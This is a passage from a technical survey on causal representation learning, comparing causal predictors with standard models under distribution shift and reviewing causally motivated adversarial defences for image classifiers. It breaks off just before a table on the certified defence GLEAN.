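Network size can't explain these differences, since all the models had almost the same architecture. But size did matter for capturing the factors, because no model with the smaller architecture of earlier work captured all seven. Weak supervision may account for part of the link, since only weakly supervised models became highly disentangled, and the training pairs could have improved their codes in other ways.

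Adding noise to the training images made a bigger difference when the encoder faced unfamiliar images. It significantly reduced errors on new colours and on the 1,809 real photographs, but had no effect when the encoder had already seen the test colours. Models trained with noise located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% along each axis. Part of the noise was designed to imitate the lighting in those photographs, so the training drew on some knowledge of the shift.

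### Representing a scene as objects

An object-based model divides its representation into slots, each meant to describe one object. If one object has an unfamiliar colour, only its slot should be affected. Cropping the image or placing one object in front of another can change the visible parts of several objects at once, so slots offer less protection against these changes.

In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) tested unsupervised models trained on five data sets against shifts affecting a single object (an unseen colour, texture or shape) and shifts affecting the whole scene (cropping, occlusion or extra objects). Dittadi's thesis, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), reports that the object-based representations were generally robust to most shifts affecting objects, but doesn't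 claim the same for shifts affecting the whole scene.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compared two object-based models with two general pretrained image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, on questions about synthetic scenes. The object-based models did better on harder test combinations and were generally the better choice when training data or computing power was limited. On easier tests, the general encoders could catch up and sometimes did better, but they usually needed plenty of varied data and a larger question-answering network. Dividing a scene into objects can therefore partly make up for a lack of data or computing power, at least in synthetic scenes.

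A model doesn't have to learn this division itself. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes OCCAM, which uses a general segmentation model to outline the objects in a picture. It then cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey, and passes the crop to a pretrained image classifier. On images with misleading backgrounds, classification was better with these outlines than with outlines from an object-based learning method. Greying out the background also usually worked better than giving the classifier the full picture with the object marked.

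This procedure is effective for recognising a cow on a beach, but its success depends mostly on the pretrained networks. The designers supply the causal knowledge by deciding that the object determines the label and the background doesn't. If the label depended on the background, as in habitat recognition, the same procedure would remove the cause. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) studies the object representations that form inside segmentation models, so pretraining may also produce some of the structure that object-based methods try to build in.

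### Whether models recover the causal variables

Causal representation learning aims to recover both the variables behind an image and the causal relations among them. If a method fails to recover these, its accuracy under distribution shift is no evidence about whether having the right variables helps. Researchers therefore need to check recovery separately from accuracy.

The usual measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each true variable $z_i$ with a different learned component $\hat z_{\pi(i)}$, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest score:

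$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big|\text{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

A perfect code has an MCC of 1, but a thoroughly mixed one can score well above 0. In the dot example, $u$ and $v$ each have a correlation of 0.71 with position and with brightness (ignoring signs), so the MCC is 0.71. Four independent variables mixed evenly would score 0.5. Researchers often also report $R^2$, which here is the share of variation in the true variables that a regression on the whole code can explain. For $u$ and $v$ it is 1, because the code has lost no information.

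*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces 24 detailed simulated scenes with known causal variables. The table shows averages over three still-image scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder on a spring, and refracted light.

| Method | MCC | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained on the true variables | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
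| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The supervised result shows that the encoder can extract the necessary information from the images. Contrastive learning also captured nearly all of this information but did not separate the variables. Both this method and the multiview method were designed to recover groups of variables, so a low MCC is less of a failure for them. On two video scenes, none of the five methods tested had an MCC much above 0.25.

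The scenes did not meet all the methods' assumptions. Sufficient change needs at least $2n+1$ views of the data, where $n$ is the number of variables that differ between views, and these scenes had only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a version of the spring scene with enough views, the method's MCC clearly improved. In a separate test, they gave the method wrong labels for which environment each image came from, and its $R^2$ fell to −6.8. The method therefore depends on information about environments that may be missing or wrong in real data.

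A simpler physical system also proved too difficult. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters, and a camera. The five causal variables are the brightness of the light's red, green and blue components and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary supervised network can reliably recover all five from the photographs.

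Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, and none recovered the variables consistently. A contrastive method, given 60,000 photographs from six environments, had an MCC of 0.29 and returned a very different causal graph on each of five runs. On simulated images of the same tunnel, its MCC was 0.89. The main difference is that the simulator always produces the same image from the same settings, while the real light source and sensors add noise. They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to this noise.

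Most of the tested methods already failed on the simulated data, so noise isn't the only problem. The multiview method failed to separate the two filter angles, even though one of its inputs was a sensor reading almost perfectly correlated with the second angle. Gamella and colleagues argue that a method that fails in this controlled setting will probably fail in more complex ones, but that success in the tunnel wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere.

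## Tests of causal predictors on real data

Tests on real data, unlike those on synthetic data, require someone to judge which variables are causes, and can only use shifts that already exist between the places, periods or groups in the data. The largest such test found no benefit from restricting a model to causal features. Researchers disagree about whether this result shows a weakness in the causal argument or in the data sets.

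### Sixteen tasks with expert-chosen causes

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data are tables of measured variables, and each data set is divided into domains (another word for environments), so they could train a model on some domains and test it on others. They sorted the features of each task using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner:

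- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it.
- The arguably causal features include all the causal ones. They also include features that affect the target but may be affected by it in return, and features that plausibly affect it.
- A feature is anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

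One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the domains. Of the 25 features, Nastl and Hardt classed four as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. They classed 17 as arguably causal, including those four and others such as obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol and current smoking. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin therapy can also cause weight gain, so the influence may run both ways. They classed six features as anti-causal: high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke and current health insurance. People with diabetes have a reason to buy insurance because treatment is expensive.

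The strict list is far from the complete set of direct causes that the worst-case theorem requires. It omits obesity, and it includes education, which presumably affects diabetes mainly through things like diet and weight. The wider list probably contains more direct causes, but some of its features are partly effects of the target. Nastl and Hardt describe both lists as approximations based on expert knowledge and limited to the variables in the data, and note that hidden common causes may link the causal features to the target. Their experiment therefore tests what a careful practitioner can achieve with causal knowledge, rather than the theorem itself.

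### All features did better

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tried 50 settings for each method and kept the version with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domains. They trained 42,000 models for the main results.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Models with all features had the highest in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, within error bars | 16 of 16 |
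| Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal ones on both measures, within error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features essentially predicted the most common label | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| The shift gap was indistinguishable for all features and arguably causal ones | 15 of 16 |

If the causal argument is right, causal predictors should be somewhat less accurate on familiar data but lose less accuracy on unfamiliar data. In these tasks they were less accurate on familiar data, but their shift gap was better only for hospital mortality, where they achieved it by predicting the most common label. If 90% of patients survive in one hospital and 89% in another, a model that always predicts survival has a shift gap of only −1 point, but it never identifies a patient at risk.

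The size of the effect varied widely between tasks. On the diabetes task, the accuracies Nastl and Hardt plot differ by about one percentage point, at roughly 87–88% in-distribution and 83% out-of-distribution, so the choice of features hardly mattered. On the income task, out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 80%, a range that includes a baseline that always gives the same answer.

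Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than the constant baseline in-distribution, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out-of-distribution. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five. A feature that is useless alone can still help when combined with others. For example, high blood pressure might be a poor clue to diabetes unless the model also includes the person's weight.

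### Letting an algorithm find the causes

Nastl and Hardt also tested whether algorithms could do better than the experts' feature selections. They ran IRM and four related causal methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of the five methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features, and their accuracy usually fell between that of the two expert selections. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found features similar to the ones the experts chose, or may simply have been poor predictors.

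Algorithms that search for causes in data rarely found any. Invariant causal prediction found at least one cause in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results. The PC algorithm, which infers causes from patterns of statistical independence, found causes in 4 of 14 tasks. It identified a person's occupation and the number of weeks they had worked in the past year as causes of unemployment. Nastl and Hardt agree that occupation is a cause but regard weeks worked as an effect of unemployment.

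Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether a few misclassified features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. Using all features remained best in every task except predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. In that task, every subset that did better left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this exception, but it doesn't favour causal predictors, because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

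### Why the theorem didn't help

Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory, but suggest that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. One possible reason is that the shifts were too mild. In their synthetic experiments, as in the river example, causal features gave the best out-of-distribution accuracy only under a strong shift.

They also describe a case in which using all features is the right choice. Suppose the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same probability of each label in every domain. The best possible classifier is then the same in all of them. A flexible model with few features and plenty of data from one domain can get close to this classifier, so it will work in the others too.

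A third reason, more damaging to the causal argument, is that the mechanism itself may differ between domains. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists generally don't expect causal relationships to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. The theorem's guarantee fails when the mechanism differs, whereas under mild shifts it still holds but isn't needed. Nastl and Hardt's results don't show which explanation applies to which task.

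### DomainBed

Image researchers had already seen a similar result. Domain generalisation means training on several domains and predicting well in a new one, such as training on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classifying sketches. By 2020 there were dozens of methods for it, but their inventors had tested them with different networks and often did not report how they had chosen settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test suite, DomainBed, and used it to compare ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM, on seven image data sets. Every method used the same network on a given data set and had the same number of attempts to find good settings. The full comparison required training 45,900 networks.

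The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy in per cent for ERM and IRM. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all data sets | IRM, all data sets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
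| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever way Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. Their ERM also beat all previously published results, probably because it used a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing a new method with a weak version of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim that the specialised methods can never help.

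Colored MNIST is the one data set in DomainBed where the relationship between images and labels clearly changes from domain to domain. Colour correlates with the label in the same direction in two of its domains and in the opposite direction in the third. The data set was built around the problem IRM was designed to solve, and IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on it, but only when the researchers chose the settings using images from the test domain. They don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, since in practice nobody has those images. On the other six data sets, IRM's average was 1.8 points below ERM's even when the settings were chosen this way.

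Most of these networks had already trained on a large collection of photographs, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises the concern that their initial weights may have contained information about the supposedly unseen test domain. This could make any method look more robust than it is.

A newer benchmark is slightly more favourable to specialised methods. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ERM with eight methods for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and concluded that the gains over ERM were only marginal. This fits their results on judging sentiment, where the best method reached 66.6% and ERM 65.6%. But the gain was more than marginal in diagnosing motor faults, where the best method reached 78.2% and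 ERM 69.9%.

The best method also changed from task to task. One method came first on a data set for recognising actions from video and sound, but last on the motor data. The benchmark shows that ERM is still hard to beat consistently, but it provides no direct evidence about causal features because none of the eight methods is specifically causal.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain why ERM does so well. It compared many models on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task about the poses of objects, and found that in-distribution accuracy was strongly correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy. This held across architectures, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17,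 a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

The relationship is close to a straight line after a probit transformation. This replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In its simplest form, the pattern is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})$$

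where ID stands for in-distribution, OOD for out-of-distribution, and $a$ is the same for all models. If $a = 2$, a model with 84% accuracy in-distribution has about 69% out-of-distribution, and one with 97.7% has about 84%.

If this pattern held for every shift, improving in-distribution accuracy would be the way to improve out-of-distribution accuracy, and discarding an informative feature because it isn't a cause would usually lower both. To show a benefit of its own, a causal model would need higher out-of-distribution accuracy than the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. Researchers call this gain "effective robustness".

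### What a benchmark needs to contain

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) reply in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these benchmarks can't show whether avoiding spurious correlations helps. If the spurious correlations in the training data still hold in the test data, a model that relies on them will do well. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that for a test to be useful, the non-causal correlations must either reverse out-of-distribution or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

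This example shows what "sufficiently" means. Suppose a classifier can identify an animal by its shape, which is right 75% of the time everywhere, or by its background, which is right 90% of the time in training. One model always uses the shape, another always uses the background, and a third picks between them at random for each image. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| How often the background is right | Shape only | Half and half | Background only |
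|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 75 | 82.5 | 90 |
| 80% | 75 | 77.5 | 80 |
| 60% | 75 | 67.5 | 60 |
| 10% | 75 | 42.5 | 10 |

If the background predicts the correct label 80% of the time in the new data, the background-only model loses ten points and is still the best of the three. A researcher would see accuracy on the line and might conclude that relying on the background does no harm. Once the background predicts the correct label less than 75% of the time, the order reverses, and the models that were best in training become the worst. In this example, the harm from the spurious feature becomes visible exactly when accuracy on the line disappears.

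In the 2026 version of their paper, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions of this kind and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They checked leading data sets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They list the few that meet the conditions and recommend looking for natural interventions, which are unplanned events, such as a pandemic, that change the data.

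This is a good objection to using the benchmarks as evidence that spurious correlations are harmless. But a benchmark selected because it contains harmful shifts can't show how common such shifts are. Someone deciding whether to use a causal method needs to know both how much it helps when a correlation breaks down and how often that happens. Most existing data sets show accuracy on the line, which is some evidence that harmful shifts are uncommon, at least among the shifts researchers have chosen to collect.

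A benchmark without accuracy on the line isn't necessarily useful either. If a shift is so severe that every model fails, out-of-distribution accuracy will also be unrelated to in-distribution accuracy, and researchers can't learn from the data which features are stable.

### Subsets where better models do worse

Harmful shifts might also exist in the current benchmarks but disappear in the averages. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for them with a method called OODSelect:

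1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same training domains.
2. Record which test examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of test examples on which the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy do worst.
4. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

In the third step, a vector $s$ of zeros and ones marks the chosen examples, and the search solves

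$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big) \quad \text{with exactly } S \text{ examples chosen}$$

where the correlation is across models, after the probit transformation. The table shows the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3.

| Data set | Test examples | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
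| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS (objects, four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS (objects, four artistic styles) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

On Terra Incognita, the data Beery and colleagues collected, the correlation was 0.89 across the whole test set and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the excluded images included daylight photographs of bobcats in the middle of the frame, like those in training. On the chest X-rays, the correlation fell from 0.86 to −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged area around the heart or disease of the membrane around the lungs.

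A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls are important. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero. The subsets that the search found therefore aren't just collections of difficult or mislabelled images. The pattern also held for models that the search hadn't used, so it isn't an accident of particular networks. A spurious correlation is still only an inferred cause, because better models might do worse on infrared pictures for some other reason.

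The correlation also measures how consistent the decline is, not how large it is. On the chest X-rays, the relationship is negative for 77% of the images but positive for the full set. For the overall relationship to be positive, accuracy on the remaining 23% must rise more than three times as fast as it falls on the rest (ignoring the probit transformation). A hospital that switched to a model with higher in-distribution accuracy would probably still make fewer errors overall, but its predictions would be slightly less accurate for patients in the larger group. Whether that's acceptable depends on who those patients are and how serious the errors are.

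### Study design can hide the trade-off

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, had found inverse patterns two years earlier without selecting particular test examples. They mainly studied Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue from a new hospital. The data set's creators had trained ten networks from different random seeds. Teney, Lin and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, for between one and ten passes through the data, using ten new random seeds for each network. This gave 1,000 models. They trained another 24,000 with a method that encourages models to rely on different features.

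For several of the ten networks, out-of-distribution accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy, then fell as in-distribution accuracy continued to improve. The best model for the new hospital was therefore not the best for the old hospitals. This trade-off was clearer among the 24,000 more varied models, and with some seeds it was visible only on close inspection.

Teney and colleagues then showed how an ordinary study would have missed the inverse pattern. The pattern vanished when they kept only the models with ten passes of ordinary training and plotted all ten networks together. The remaining models had almost the same in-distribution accuracy, but their out-of-distribution accuracy varied widely. They argue that earlier studies often examined too narrow a range of models. Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy narrows the range further, because it discards models that are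 less accurate on familiar data but more accurate on unfamiliar data.

This criticism applies to one of DomainBed's three ways of choosing settings and partly to Nastl and Hardt's study. Nastl and Hardt also chose models by in-distribution accuracy, but they did so separately for each method and set of features, so they never rejected a causal predictor for being less accurate than a model with all the features. They may still have missed versions of either kind of model that had better out-of-distribution accuracy.

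Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further data sets. One contains scientific preprint abstracts from different periods, which a language model sorts into 172 categories. Another is Waterbirds, a synthetic set in which the association between birds and backgrounds reverses in the test data. The simplest models they trained on Waterbirds had in-distribution accuracies of roughly 87% to 97%, and accuracies of roughly 52% to 88% on the worst combination of bird and background.

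*Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports a similar trade-off in a large vision-language model. Fine-tuning helped the model with spurious features but reduced its overall performance by about 14%.

Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse patterns are. They expect these patterns under fairly large shifts, but they expect in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy to rise together under mild shifts and no model to work under extreme ones. Some methods also avoid the trade-off. On Camelyon17, methods that add knowledge about the task have exceeded both the highest in-distribution and the highest out-of-distribution accuracy that Teney and colleagues measured. That knowledge need not be causal, and none of these inverse patterns shows that a model restricted to causal features would have done better.

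### Shifts that could favour causal predictors

The evidence against restricting a model to causal features is strong for ordinary tabular data, where it held across 16 tasks and many checks. There is much less evidence either way for shifts that reverse a correlation, because few real data sets are known to contain one. Nastl and Hardt compared accuracy over whole domains, which could hide groups of people for whom the causal predictor is better. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such groups in images and text, but did not include tabular data or compare causal features with all features. Running their search on the 16 tabular tasks would show whether predictors that use all features fail on some groups, and whether causal predictors avoid those failures.

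Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical tasks where causal methods may be useful. One is to use hospital records to predict whether people with pneumonia will die outside hospital. If doctors give the most intensive care to the patients they consider most at risk, a dangerous condition can be associated with survival in the records but with death outside hospital. The other is to predict hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. Such a change can alter how staff record a symptom without altering its effect on the patient. They also mention promising results on Terra Incognita and a version of PACS with added spurious correlations.

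Even on data like these, a causal method's advantage depends on the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tested several standard methods on Colored MNIST. When colour correlated with the label in the same direction in every training domain, the methods failed badly on the domain where the correlation was reversed. Adding another training domain of the same kind did not help, but adding one with the reversed correlation brought their worst-case accuracy much closer to their typical accuracy. Varied training domains, which methods like IRM need, can therefore make simpler methods more robust too.

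## Attacks on classifiers designed with causal ideas

Several research groups have built image classifiers meant to resist adversarial examples by relying on causal features. Most of these classifiers divide the network's internal signal into a causal part, such as the animal, and a confounding part that is merely correlated with the label, such as the background. The published gains in robust accuracy are mostly small. The most robust of these classifiers also use adversarial training, so it is hard to tell how much the causal design contributes.

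### Averaging over the background

Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, describe the common design. The network splits its signal for an image $X$ into a causal part $c$ and a confounding part $s$. It then averages its prediction over the possible values of $s$, using the back-door formula from causal inference:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_{s} P(Y \mid X, s)\,P(s)$$

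The expression $do(X)$ stands for an intervention on $X$. An ordinary classifier estimates $P(Y \mid X)$, which weights each background by how likely it is given the image, whereas the back-door formula uses how common each background is overall.

Suppose an animal's outline is unclear. In the training data, animals with this outline are cows 95% of the time on grass and 45% of the time on sand, and half of all pictures show grass. For a picture on sand, an ordinary classifier puts the probability of a cow at 45% and outputs "camel". The back-door formula gives $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.70$ whatever the background, so the answer is always "cow".

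Real classifiers can only approximate this. Nobody can sum over every possible background, so designers sample some of them or add random noise to $s$. The network also has to learn to separate $c$ from $s$, and may get it wrong.

Even a perfect average over backgrounds protects only against changes in $s$. An attacker can still make the network extract the wrong $c$, as with any encoder, and the average then combines that wrong $c$ with every background.

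### CausalAdv

*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) starts from a causal graph in which content and style together produce the image, but only content determines the label. An attacker adds a perturbation calculated from the image, the label and the network's parameters. Since people don't notice the perturbation, Zhang and colleagues assume that it doesn't change the content. They conclude that networks are vulnerable because they rely on spurious correlations between style and label.

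That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. In the earlier example with 10,000 true causes, the model was easy to attack even though it used no spurious features.

Their training method works as follows:

1. A standard network turns the image into an internal representation.
2. One linear layer extracts the content from this representation, and a classifier $h$ uses it to predict the label.
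3. A second linear layer, orthogonal to the first, extracts the style. If the representation is normally distributed, this makes content and style independent.
4. Random noise around the style signal stands in for all the other possible styles, and a second classifier $g$ predicts the label from the result.
5. Projected gradient descent (PGD) produces an attacked copy of each training image, and both classifiers learn to label the original and the copy correctly.

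With $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the usual classification loss, the objective is

$$L(h(x+\delta), y) + \gamma L(h(x), y) + \lambda\big[L(g(x+\delta), y) + \beta L(g(x), y)\big]$$

If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both zero, only the first term is left, which is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues point this out and note a similar relationship to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that encourages the network to give the same answer for an image and its attacked copy. The causal addition is the part multiplied by $\lambda$. It trains a second classifier to predict the label from style, even under attack, rather than making the network discard style.

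The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, under a PGD attack with 20 steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 83.6 | 51.9 |
| Mądry with the causal addition | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| TRADES | 81.4 | 53.6 |
| TRADES with the causal addition | 81.2 | 54.6 |

The first addition raises robust accuracy by 2.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.1. The second raises robust accuracy by 0.9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.2. These figures come from the best version of each network saved during training. Comparing the final versions instead increases the first addition's gain in robust accuracy to 5.4 points, because Mądry's method loses robust accuracy late in training. Keeping an earlier version avoids most of that loss.

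On a larger network under AutoAttack, TRADES reached 52.5% accuracy, the causal version 54.1%, and hypersphere embedding, an earlier variant of adversarial training, 53.7%. The causal version also adds a second classifier with its own adversarial loss, so we can't tell from these comparisons whether the gain came from the split into content and style.

### When the background helps

Treating everything except the object as a nuisance can throw away useful information. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, removed the backgrounds from ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell considerably for some classes but barely changed or rose for others.

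Luo and colleagues therefore estimate whether each image's background helps or misleads a classifier. They cover the object with noise and measure how the classifier's confidence in the correct class changes. During adversarial training, this estimate determines how much their method corrects for the background. An earlier version always removed the background's whole contribution. They report better clean and robust accuracy than comparable methods with the same architectures, data and training schedules.

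They call the result "causal alignment", but a background that helps predict the label does not cause it, just as the gauge reading does not cause the river's height.

### CAFE

Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, use another tool from causal inference, the instrumental variable. Their introductory example is the effect of education on earnings. Family background may influence both, so the correlation between education and earnings doesn't equal the effect. Living near a college affects how much education people get but presumably has no other effect on their earnings. Researchers can therefore use distance from a college to isolate variation in education that is unrelated to family background.

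In their method, CAFE, the instrument is the difference between a network's internal features for an attacked image and for the original. One small network learns to turn this difference into "causal features" that lead to the correct label, and a second searches for the feature changes that make this hardest. Kim and colleagues then train the classifier with an extra loss term that brings the features of attacked images closer to the causal features.

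They added this term to five kinds of adversarial training, on three networks and three data sets. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 45 comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. Clean accuracy fell in 32 and rose in 13. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results in per cent, without and with CAFE.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Mądry | 78.5 → 78.4 | 40.7 → 42.7 |
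| VGG-16, TRADES | 79.5 → 77.0 | 41.8 → 42.7 |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry | 84.3 → 85.7 | 45.6 → 49.5 |
| WideResNet-34-10, HELP | 83.8 → 83.1 | 50.3 → 51.3 |

The gains are consistent, and the third row shows an improvement on both measures, but the gains were usually smaller for stronger starting methods. HELP is an improved form of adversarial training that does not use instrumental variables. Without CAFE, it was more robust on CIFAR-10 than Mądry's method with CAFE on all three networks.

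The causal interpretation is also doubtful. A valid instrument can be linked to the outcome only through the treatment, which here means the features of the attacked image. As evidence that their instrument meets this condition, Kim and colleagues passed the feature difference alone through the rest of the network and got an accuracy of 0.0%, which they take to mean that the difference carries no useful information about the label. But CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so an uninformative signal should score about 10%, and a score of zero means that the signal reliably counts against the correct class.

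This is unsurprising, because the attacker uses the correct label to construct the perturbation. In the education example, this would be like using people's earnings to decide who lives near a college. CAFE's extra training term may help whether or not the instrument is valid, because it pulls features towards ones that produce the right answer.

### Why defences fail after publication

Attacks that follow gradients can fail even when inputs that would fool the classifier are close by. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

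Testing a defence properly therefore requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) set out criteria for such attacks. Defences that look strong under standard attacks can fail under adaptive ones. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for automated attacks on published defences, cites a paper that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

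Causal classifiers often contain parts that could hide gradients, such as random noise, masks that switch pixels off, and averages over stored backgrounds. An attacker can counter the noise by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used checklist that calls for several kinds of attack and for checks that each has converged. AutoAttack partly meets these requirements by combining four attacks, including Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Variety matters particularly for adversarially trained networks. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) points out that tests relying on PGD can overstate these networks' robustness because they were trained against PGD.

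Zhang and colleagues tested CausalAdv with an adaptive attack. They added the causal terms of their training objective to the attacker's objective, and accuracy fell only from 51.82% to 51.68%. They also found that a one-step attack did less damage than a 20-step one, as one would expect if the gradients are informative.

However, accuracy fell to 48.05% when the standard attack ran for 100 steps instead of 20. The 20-step attack had therefore not converged, so accuracy under the adaptive attack may be overstated if that attack also used 20 steps. The AutoAttack results are better evidence that the defence works.

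Kim and colleagues report no attack designed specifically against CAFE. This matters less than it would for some other defences, because CAFE changes only the training. The finished classifier is an ordinary network with no noise or masks, so AutoAttack can use its true gradients.

### GLEAN: a certified defence

A certified defence proves that no attack below a certain size can change its answer, so nobody needs to guess which attack is the strongest. One common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most frequent answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then the answer can't change as long as the perturbation's Euclidean length is below

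$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation. With $\sigma = 0.12$, $p_A = 0.95$ and $p_B = 0.05$, this radius is about 0.20.

*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin et al., 2024) combines smoothing with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in a method called GLEAN. GLEAN uses IRM to train an encoder that should keep only the causal features, and adds the noise to these features instead of to the pixels. The features of two images are never further apart than the images themselves, so this encoder can't magnify a small change in the image, unlike the one in the earlier brightness example. A guarantee for the features therefore also holds for the pixels.

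They tested GLEAN against four other smoothing methods under distribution shift, such as the reversed colours in Colored MNIST. The table shows certified accuracy, the percentage of test images whose predicted label is correct and provably doesn't change within the given radius. Each cell gives the best result from the other methods at that radius, followed by GLEAN's.

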